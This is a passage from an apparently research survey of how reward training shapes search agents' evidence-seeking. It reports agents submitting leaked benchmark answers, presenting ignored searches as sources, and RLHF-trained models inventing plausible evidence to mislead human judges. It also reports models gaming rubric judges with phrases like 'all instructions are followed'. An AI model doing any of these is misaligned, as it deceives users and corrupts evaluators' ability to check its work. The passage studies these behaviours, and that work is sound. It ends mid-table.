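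This happened on about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, which has difficult science questions. In one log, the agent compared its own answer with the posted one and submitted the posted one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents were more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, one by more than 10 percentage points and the other by more than 20. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, that amounts to at most about half a point on the whole exam, which could still change the order of two closely ranked models.

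Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were also lower when the agents could find only pages from before each benchmark's release. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in similar tests, so the rates for Perplexity's agents don't apply to search agents in general.

Leaks can be far more common on older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions and searched the pages it retrieved, including some on exam-preparation sites, for the answers. They separated three kinds of leak: a link to a page associated with the benchmark, a page with the question but not the answer, and a page with both. Their counts imply that the agent found a page with both for 24.3% of the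 questions in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, but for less than 8% in each of the other five sets.

Only the leaked answers clearly helped. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time on the next turn. The 19% understates what the agent knew, because a turn without an answer counted as wrong. Its accuracy on the whole set without search, 72.5%, is a better guide. If it had answered the leaked questions only that well, its overall score would have been about 5 points lower than the actual 87.3%.

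Wang and colleagues estimate the score inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where it retrieved no suspicious link, 20.8%. But they detected leaked answers for only three questions, which can add at most 2 points to the overall score. The rest of the difference could arise because the questions without suspicious links were harder.

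An agent that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks cannot have added much to its score. The 97% may include answers that the model memorised from such pages during training.

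Developers have begun to report these cases themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company blocked certain sites when it tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam. It also used another model to flag transcripts in which the agent might have found answers online, checked those by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A better detector later found three missed cases, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three more cases on BrowseComp lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

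When a team of agents ran BrowseComp, the new detector flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the team still got eight right, so it could evidently have found most of these answers by legitimate means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists blocked sites for both benchmarks.

### Hacking, error or memory?

These cases are easy to confuse, because all but one of them can earn full marks. The fragrance question shows the differences:

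| What the agent does | Reward | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "McComb" from memory and says so | 1 | Use of model memory |
| Runs a search, ignores the results, answers "McComb" from memory and presents the search as its source | 1 | Reward hacking, if training encouraged it |
| Misreads the passage and names another town | 0 | Error |
| Finds a copy of the test question with its answer | 1 | Leaked answer |

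Training on outcomes tends to make errors rarer, but it does not directly discourage an agent from searching and then ignoring the results. A single trajectory isn't enough to establish that this is reward hacking. Researchers need to show that the behavior becomes more common during training because it increases reward, and that it defeats what the developer wanted. If the developer wanted only correct answers, an agent that gets them from memory meets that goal.

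Changing the evidence is the most direct way to test whether an agent uses it, but an agent can take the changed evidence into account and still give the same answer. As in the two-town example, a single contrary result may rightly lower an agent's confidence without changing its answer. Ma and colleagues' definition helps by including reasoning as well as answers, but a researcher who looked only at the answers would mistake justified confidence for hacking. Questions about invented facts, like Xiao and Yu's, avoid this problem.

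Leaked answers don't fit the definition of reward hacking neatly either, since no training takes place during a test. The agent may also have come across the page while looking for ordinary information. CAISI calls such cases solution contamination and distinguishes them from grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies an automatic scoring rule without doing the task. Among attempts at 40 computer security challenges, it found four in which OpenAI's GPT-5 or o3 succeeded with the help of solutions posted online. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, though attempts to cheat were much more common. If an agent could find its training questions online, an outcome reward would reinforce looking for them, and the leak would then cause reward hacking.

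### Who is harmed?

Answering from memory often gives the user a correct answer sooner. But it does harm when the fact has changed since the model's training, or when the model is confident and wrong. A user who knows the answer came from memory can allow for these risks.

When an agent searches but ignores what it finds, users may mistake an answer from memory for one that has been checked. Suppose the agent's memory is right 70% of the time and a proper check would be right 90% of the time. A user who sees a search and assumes that the agent checked will expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get 30. If the agent cites pages that don't support a correct answer, anyone who follows the citations has to do the research again. Neither problem shows up in accuracy on questions that the model can answer from memory.

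Leaked answers harm people who choose an agent by its benchmark score. A hospital might buy an agent because it did well on medical exams, but the hospital's doctors will ask about patients whose cases do not appear on any exam-preparation site. Someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a correct answer from a page that discusses exactly that question loses nothing, since finding such pages is what a search agent is for.

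## What changes when a reader's approval is the reward?

Some questions, such as whether to ban bottled water, have no reference answer. To train agents on them, developers reward answers approved by a reader, which may be a person, a reward model or a language model with a rubric. An agent can then raise its score by being more convincing as well as by being right. In the earlier two-query comparison, the confirmatory query was the better choice when the reader approved only of support for their own belief. Real readers and model judges are less extreme, but they also give credit for weak evidence, and models trained on their approval learn to exploit this. It is much less clear whether such training also changes which sources an agent looks for.

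### Comparing answers by their references

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". Each model could search Bing, follow links and quote extracts in a text-only browser. It then wrote an answer from the extracts and cited them as references.

Paid labellers compared pairs of answers, spending about ten minutes on each pair. Under the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if it was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and labellers did not have to do their own research. Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdicts, about 16,000 of them, to train a reward model.

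In WebGPT's best system, a model trained to imitate human browsing answered each question 64 times, and the reward model selected one of the answers. Labellers preferred the selected answers to the imitation model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less. Labellers preferred its answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

Labellers who follow this procedure can catch a claim that its reference does not support, but they can't see pages that the agent left out or never looked for. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for choosing sources that will persuade labellers, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

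They also ran a small test of that tendency. For each of 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. The models tended to answer affirming questions less accurately. But they rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the stance of the question had no clear effect on this.

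Nakano and colleagues call the accuracy result only suggestive because the sample was small. The questions also differ in difficulty. The date of the moon landing, for example, is easy to look up. Because the test covered only systems that used the reward model, it can't show whether selecting for approval made them more sensitive to a question's stance.

### What do readers approve of?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website. Visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models, and could vote for the answer they preferred. Nearly all the models had web search. The researchers then estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning votes. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

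Longer answers did better (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. An agent trained to win these votes might therefore gain almost as much from an irrelevant citation as from a supporting one.

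These are correlations, and they may arise partly because long answers contain more citations of both kinds. WebGPT's labellers had detailed instructions for checking support, so they may have been harder to impress.

The type of source mattered too, though less. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, with coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too old for questions about current events. Training on such votes could shift an agent towards some kinds of source. The study did not measure voters' prior beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they preferred answers that agreed with those beliefs.

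### Wrong answers that convince more people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval, affects the people who judge its answers. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a task-specific reward model, which predicted how people rate such arguments. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots.

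Thirty-five people judged answers from before and after training, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward model | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate | All judgements that were wrong |
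|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The share of correct answers barely changed under either reward, but the model learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before training, it already invented evidence, though people sometimes noticed that the evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the evidence it invented was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

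As a check, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose far less than with the approval rewards. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This resembles the pattern in SeekBench, where training on outcomes improved agents' answers more than their reasoning.

The model was given the passage with the question and ran no searches, so the experiment shows selective quotation rather than selective searching. The evaluators also had only three minutes, enough for someone who reads 250 words a minute to get through about a fifth of an average passage (about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words). People with more time would probably accept fewer wrong answers, but a busy reader of a research report with dozens of sources is in much the same position as the evaluators.

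### Scoring reports with a rubric

For long reports, several recent systems replace the human reader with a rubric and a model judge. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent in this way. For each criterion in the rubric, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score of a report is

score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ (positive weights)

where the sum in the numerator covers all criteria. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

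Other systems use stricter rules. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes counting partial passes on positive criteria as failures, because models and human experts agreed less often about partial passes. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge receives the supporting evidence for each factual criterion and is told not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics.

Even a strict judge can only apply the criteria in its rubric. Suppose a rubric for a report on a medical treatment has four equally weighted criteria: how the treatment works, the dose, the side effects and the trials that found a benefit. A report that omits every trial that found no benefit can still score 1. Adding an equally weighted fifth criterion for those trials would lower its score to 0.8. *RubricArmor* (2026) identifies missing criteria as a general weakness of rubrics written by language models, since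 a report can fail an essential requirement without losing any reward.

The source of the criteria therefore matters. In DR Tulu, the software usually runs the question as a web search, and a language model writes the initial criteria from the results. A leading question could return one-sided results, much as narrow queries did for participants in Leung and Urminsky's studies, and so produce one-sided criteria.

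The language model also adds criteria during training by comparing several of the agent's attempts. If one attempt finds an important opposing study, the new criteria can require it, but the comparison can't reveal a study that every attempt missed. The model can add penalties for tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

### How agents exploit a judge

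During early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, a model learned to mislead the judge by adding crude remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The developers solved this by adding two criteria that required the judge to look for such tricks.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for less obvious exploits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and scientific questions without searching. Training runs in the same field differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or the larger gpt-oss-120b (strong). Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models recheck the answers on the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, and calculated how much of that new credit all three rejected.

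| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the credit the model was still gaining by the end of training was undeserved. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. An agent could exploit the last mistake by citing pages that are on the right subject but do not support its point.

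A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with that judge, models applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but when the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

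Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on the answer being accurate or leaving something out. They ran each set-up only once and did not test this explanation by changing the weights. If they are right, this kind of weighting could make reports either more or less one-sided. A good rubric could make reports more balanced by rewarding them for including opposing evidence, but it is much harder to list in advance all the ways a report might mislead.

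Neither this experiment nor DR Tulu's comparison of judges shows how the judge affects an agent's choice of sources. Shao, Asai and colleagues replaced the OpenAI models that wrote and applied the rubrics with Qwen3-8B, the small model they had built the agent from. After 1,000 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with the OpenAI models, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Two agents with such similar scores could still have read quite different sources.

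Researchers could measure the effect on sources by training two copies of the same agent with different judges, one of which gives higher scores to reports that agree with the question's premise, and comparing how much opposing evidence each copy retrieves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides part of this design, a testbed in which researchers give a judge known biases and observe how a model learns to exploit them.

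### How one-sided are commercial research agents?

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial products as they stood on 27 August 2025. The audit used 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in various fields. Most of the debate questions lean one way, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained statements both for and against the view in the question. The last two columns below cover all 303 questions.

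| Product | One-sided answers | One-sided and highly confident | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
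| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 and Perplexity both gave fewer one-sided answers in deep research mode than in ordinary web search. Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions. GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not.

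A one-sided answer may be reasonable when someone asks for one side, such as reasons to ban bottled water, and a single opposing sentence would have made the answer count as balanced. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so some one-sided answers may reflect one-sided evidence. They also examined the final answers and listed sources but not the agents' searches, so they couldn't tell whether an agent never looked for opposing evidence or found it and left it out. Xiao and Yu could tell the difference in cases where users suggested a wrong answer.

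The citation figures may also be unreliable. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in its table. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. It gave about 0.2 citations per statement, and 58.0% of those citations were accurate, which suggests that sources should support up to about 12% of its statements. According to the audit, they supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements.

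The audit compares finished products without varying how developers trained them, so it can't show whether rewarding approval made the answers one-sided. Newer models have also appeared since the audit.

### Would it help to make agents debate?

Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a possible remedy for selective references. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Rewarding each side for convincing a judge encourages it to present evidence the other leaves out.

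The birthplace example shows which searches debate would reward. Suppose the judge believes town A with probability 0.7, and a debater earns a reward only if the judge decides on town B, leaving aside the other debater's evidence for now. A search for the singer's birthplace returns support for B 34% of the time, and each time the judge's belief in A falls to 0.21, so the debater wins. A search that combines the singer's name with town B returns some support 88% of the time, but the judge's belief in A falls only to 0.68, so the debater never wins. Debate therefore rewards the more informative search, provided that the judge can tell strong evidence from weak. If any page that mentions B is enough to make the judge decide on B, the debater wins more often with the second search, 88% of the time, and should run that one.

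Tests of debate have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues took example arguments and human ratings from two debate studies. In one, Michael and colleagues (2023) concluded that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts. In the other, Khan and colleagues (2024) concluded that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. But Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. All three studies asked questions about a supplied text, so debaters could choose which passages to quote but did not have to find the text themselves.

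In the system built by Dou and colleagues, agents search for evidence against each candidate answer, which makes it closer to a test of debate with search. But its benchmark scores do not show whether agents would gather evidence fairly if their reward depended on persuading a reader.

Debate could also make a settled question look open. If the question is whether the moon landing happened, one debater has to argue that it did not, and training would make that debater more persuasive. The opponent has a reason to expose an invented quotation that a hurried reader would miss, but the judge still has to recognise which side is right. MiniMax M2.5 became less accurate when Xiao and Yu told it to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis, so a judge that weighs sources as badly as that model might judge more accurately without the debate.

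## Does the training cause these habits?

Experiments that change one part of the training show that training can make an agent search more, stop searching altogether or refuse to answer. The reward is one cause, but the starting model, the search engine and the training algorithm also matter. No published experiment appears to have changed only the reward to test whether outcome rewards cause confirmatory search or the avoidance of counter-evidence.

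### Why comparing finished models is not enough

In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna usually failed to find counter-evidence after the wrong suggestion, while Claude Opus 5 found it as often as before. The two models come from different companies and differ in their base model, their imitation data and probably several rounds of rewards. Any of these could explain the gap.

Open agents with published training recipes also differ in many ways. Search-R1 learned from an exact-match reward while searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained its agent with an F1 reward on the live web, and removed training questions that the base model could answer from memory. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used F1, but trained its agent only on MuSiQue questions, with a copy of Wikipedia to search.

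Comparing a trained agent with its own base model, as SeekBench does, removes one of these differences but still combines the effects of the reward, the questions, the search engine, the prompt and the algorithm. To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher needs two training runs that differ only in the reward, and several repeats of each, because runs also differ by chance.

Testing whether training causes a habit requires a carefully chosen control. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. The task involved no searching. The share of unsound claims that the model correctly refused to act on rose from 25% to 100%. But imitation alone had already raised it to 100%, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning added. Yin also trained a placebo model on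 claims paired with the wrong answers, and it learned to reject 91.1% of sound claims. A comparison with the placebo model alone would have been misleading, because its training had taught it a habit of its own.

### What happens when only the search engine changes?

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train four copies of the same 7-billion-parameter base model, each with a different search engine (*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*). One engine returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query. The other two used E5, which compares meanings, one with a fast approximate search and the other with a slower exact search.

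| Engine | Recall of relevant text | Exact match | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 24.1% | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | Gradually increased |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | Moderate |

Better search engines also made training more stable. With BM25, the agent apparently learned to compensate for poor results by searching again, while with random passages it learned to answer from memory. In theory, training should neither encourage nor discourage useless searches that carry no penalty, so the random passages probably did some harm, perhaps by distracting the model.

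Each agent was tested with the search engine it had trained on, so the accuracy figures reflect the engine's effect both during training and during testing. Testing an agent with a different engine separates these effects. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0% when using BM25 and 42.4% when using exact E5. The agent trained with exact E5 also scored 42.4% with that engine. Training with a poor engine therefore did little lasting damage to accuracy on these questions. The search counts come from training, so they don't show whether the BM25 agent kept searching repeatedly once it had a better engine.

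The starting model also affected how much the agent searched. Jin, Yoon and colleagues repeated the training with a reasoning model of the same size. It rarely produced a valid search at first, so training had few successful searches to reinforce. It learned slowly with PPO and reached 34.4%, compared with 43.4% for the general model. When trained with GRPO, it collapsed and reached only 10.0%.

### Why did partial credit do worse than exact match?

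In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) separately changed the prompt, reward and algorithm in the Search-R1 recipe. One comparison replaced the exact match reward with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer).

Suppose the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi":

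| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 |
| She was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |

F1 gives some credit to correct answers that exact match rejects, but in this example an answer naming the wrong town scores as high as a correct answer written as a sentence.

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on F1 averaged 39.1% exact match over seven sets of questions, compared with 42.2% for the one trained on exact match. It also did worse when Xu and colleagues scored both models by F1, at 47.1% against 49.6%. The main problem was that its training collapsed, and the model increasingly gave no answer, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

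Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model can drift into not answering because it is easier. There must be another reason the F1 run was less stable than the exact-match run, because exact match also treats missing and wrong answers equally, and partial credit should, if anything, make answering more attractive.

Their remedy subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers:

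*R* = F1 − 0.1 × (no search) − 0.1 × (no answer)

With these penalties, training was stable and the averages rose to 42.9% exact match and 52.5% F1. Xu and colleagues compared this reward with an exact-match reward that had no penalties, so the result doesn't show that partial credit is better on its own. The remedy may also encourage two of the habits discussed earlier. One pointless query is enough to avoid the search penalty, and after a failed search, a guess now scores better than giving no answer.

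The clearest evidence that a reward can cause a habit comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied only the reward for abstaining. In the model that had first learned to search by imitation, abstention kept rising as they raised the reward above 0.2, reaching 33.8% of questions at 0.4, 42.1% at 0.6 and 44.1% at 0.8. An increase this steady is hard to attribute to chance. The starting model also mattered a great deal, because without the imitation stage even a small reward led the model to abstain on nearly every question.

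### How much depends on the algorithm and the questions?

Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three algorithms, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, using the same exact-match reward. REINFORCE is an older method that uses neither a critic nor a comparison within a group of attempts.

| Algorithm | Exact match | Searches, single-fact questions | Searches, multi-fact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
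| REINFORCE | 43.7% | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| PPO | 42.2% | 1.96 | 1.98 |

The PPO agent ran about two searches whatever the question, while the other two agents searched more when a question needed several facts. All three had the same outcome reward, so the reward alone does not explain the PPO agent's needless searches. Xu and colleagues suspect that PPO's critic fails to penalise redundant searches when the only reward comes at the end, but they did not test this. With a 3-billion-parameter model, all three algorithms produced an agent that searched exactly once on every question.

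The prompt also affected training in Xu and colleagues' runs. Search-R1's instruction to reason about all new information sometimes led the model to produce more and more empty reasoning markers, and eventually to stop searching or refuse to answer. Removing the instruction made training more stable and raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 42.2%.

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent three times in each set-up, which makes it somewhat less likely that their results were due to chance. Replacing F1 with a language-model judge of correctness made the agent much more accurate. When they then replaced GRPO with RLOO, which learns only from attempts by the current version of the model, the agent became more accurate still and opened more web pages.

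Changing the training questions also changed the agent's habits. When Wan and colleagues added harder questions, the agent's responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to 8,000, and it put more queries into fewer search calls. When they then removed faulty questions and kept those of medium difficulty, it opened pages more often. They interpret this as the agent reading more deeply instead of deciding too early from snippets. That is plausible, but they counted the pages it opened and did not check whether any contradicted its current answer. Each change also built on the previous one, so the effects might differ if the changes were made in another order.

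### Do good habits emerge by themselves?

Some researchers report that outcome rewards teach agents to be careful. The evidence for this falls into two groups:

| Reported change | Agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting on a failed query | ReSearch, DeepResearcher | One selected example each |
| Planning | DeepResearcher | One selected example |
| Cross-checking an answer | DeepResearcher | One selected example |
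| Admitting that it found no answer | DeepResearcher | One selected example |
| More searches, longer responses | ReSearch, DeepResearcher | Measured during training |

In the ReSearch example, the agent is asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where the politician Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The agent searches for his name and gets passages about an artist called Martín Ramírez. It writes that it made a mistake, adds "political party" to the query and searches again. Chen and colleagues call this self-elicited reflection, because neither the prompt nor the training data contained an instruction to reflect.

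After the better query, the agent states that Ramírez Pech belongs to Mexico's Labor Party, but the retrieved text, which the paper shortens, doesn't mention him. The claim may be unsupported, but any Mexican party would have led to the same correct answer. The reward would therefore have reinforced the claim along with the agent's recovery from a bad search.

In one example from DeepResearcher, the agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call but keeps searching to verify it. In another, it declines to answer because it hasn't found the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues point out that the usual accuracy measures give no credit for declining. Their F1 reward gave none either, so it is unclear why training would have strengthened that habit.

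These examples show that trained agents can behave this way. To show that training caused the behaviour, the researchers would have had to count how often it occurred before and after training. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) did this in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that they trained with GRPO and a reward of 1 for correct answers. They used a language model to judge whether each trajectory showed a given behaviour at least once.

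| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying information across sources | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| Judging which sources to trust | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Noticing and correcting mistakes | 39.7% | 11.2% |

Over the same training, accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about navigating websites, rose from 15.3% to 26.1%. This is the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can make an agent more accurate and less careful. But the fall in verification is small, and may partly reflect the model having fewer mistakes to correct. The judge could also miss any weighing of sources that the model did not write down.

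The result is consistent with SeekBench, which found that trained agents gave fewer premature answers than their base model, because an agent can learn to wait until it has found a relevant passage without learning to check whether the passage is reliable.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong then changed what the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Its average score on three web benchmarks was 13.9 with no imitation, 20.0 after imitating trajectories with correct answers, and 22.3 after imitating trajectories that showed all the careful behaviours. In a further test, careful trajectories worked about as well when they ended in wrong answers (23.5) as when they ended in right ones (23.6). The careful trajectories were also longer, so some of the benefit may have come from practice at long searches. Still, two agents with the same outcome reward can end up different because of what they imitated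 first.

### Does training improve the queries?

An agent trained for longer may reach a different point in its search, which makes its next query hard to compare with the base model's. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the base model a trained agent's search history and asked it for the next query. They did this for four training methods that differ in how they assign credit to individual steps.

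Three of the four made the queries worse at retrieving relevant documents. Three also made the agent more likely to retrieve documents it had already seen; the exception, Search-R1, learned to find different ones. Training can therefore raise accuracy without teaching a model to write better queries. This 2026 study comes closest to isolating the effect of training on what an agent looks for. But it measured only relevance and repetition, which would not reveal whether an agent's relevant documents all supported its first guess.

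Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can show when a habit appears. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports on a search agent, part of a larger team of agents, that was trained with an outcome-based reward. On 1,000 fixed questions, the share of runs without any search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% at step 400. Exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, while the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%. The agent may have stopped searching because runs with searches often failed to finish, but the test does not isolate the cause. A researcher who examined only the final model might have assumed that the agent had never learned to search.

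In other systems, training increased searching in some cases and reduced it in others. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), an existing training method raised the base model's average from 1.4 rounds of searching to 3.5. *KARL* (2026) started from GLM 4.5 Air, which tended to search exhaustively, and reinforcement learning shortened its trajectories while it solved more tasks. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) also reports shorter responses and higher rewards after an imitation stage. These systems did not all use the same reward, but the pattern suggests that training often lengthens searches that start too short and shortens those that start too long.

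### The missing experiment

A researcher could test whether outcome rewards make searches one-sided by training copies of one base model on the same questions, with the same prompt, search engine and algorithm, and changing only the reward. Useful rewards to compare would be exact match, correctness combined with a score for stated confidence, and a reader's approval. Each reward would need several runs, with checkpoints saved throughout.

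Every checkpoint would then face Xiao and Yu's fictional document collections, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. The effect of the suggestion on opening counter-evidence is

gap = (share opened with the suggestion) − (share opened without it)

and the effect of training is the gap afterwards minus the gap in the base model. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

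| Model | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| After exact-match training | 80% | 72% | −8 points |
| After approval training | 80% | 45% | −35 points |

Here exact-match training would have reduced the bias by 2 points, and approval training would have increased it by 25. Looking only at the approval-trained model would overstate the harm from training, because 10 of its 35 points of bias were present before training.

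The experiment would have to be large. With 200 collections per condition, as in Xiao and Yu's main test, the comparison between the two rewards in this example would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,200 collections per condition, or fewer if each model saw the same ones. Each reward would also need several training runs, because adding collections would not reduce the differences between runs.

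Fictional collections also allow a direct test for confirmatory queries. The researcher could build a second version of each collection in which the other answer is true, and run the agent's query on both. If the results support the agent's answer in both versions, the query could not have exposed a mistake. The ratio that Jhaveri and colleagues used in the number game cannot distinguish such queries from ones that could have exposed a mistake.

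The researcher could measure when agents stop searching by giving every checkpoint the same partly finished searches and recording whether it answers or continues. Continuing each search several times from that point would show whether more searching was worthwhile.

An agent's response to a user's suggestion depends on its trust in the user as well as its bias, so the experiment also needs agents with false beliefs of their own. Before the reward training, the researcher could teach the base model false facts about fictional people, and later ask about them with the correct documents available. If exact-match training made the agent better at abandoning those false beliefs, the reward would be correcting a habit of the base model. If the agent became worse at it than copies trained with the other rewards, the exact-match reward would be a cause of the problem.

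## Does rewarding the search itself work better?

Process rewards usually make search agents more accurate, and several designs reduce malformed, missing or needless searches. They are most convincing as a way to stop agents from answering too early. Most reward the agent for finding support for the right answer, and none directly rewards it for seeking evidence against the answer it currently favours.

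### First learn to find, then learn to answer

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two stages, a method they call DeSA. The first stage ignores the model's answer and gives an attempt a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The second stage scores the model's answer by exact match with a reference answer. Both stages use the same questions and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1.

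The table compares DeSA with the same model trained only on exact match. An attempt counts as flawed if the model skips searching, repeats a query or writes an invalid one.

| | Exact match only | DeSA, after first stage | DeSA, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
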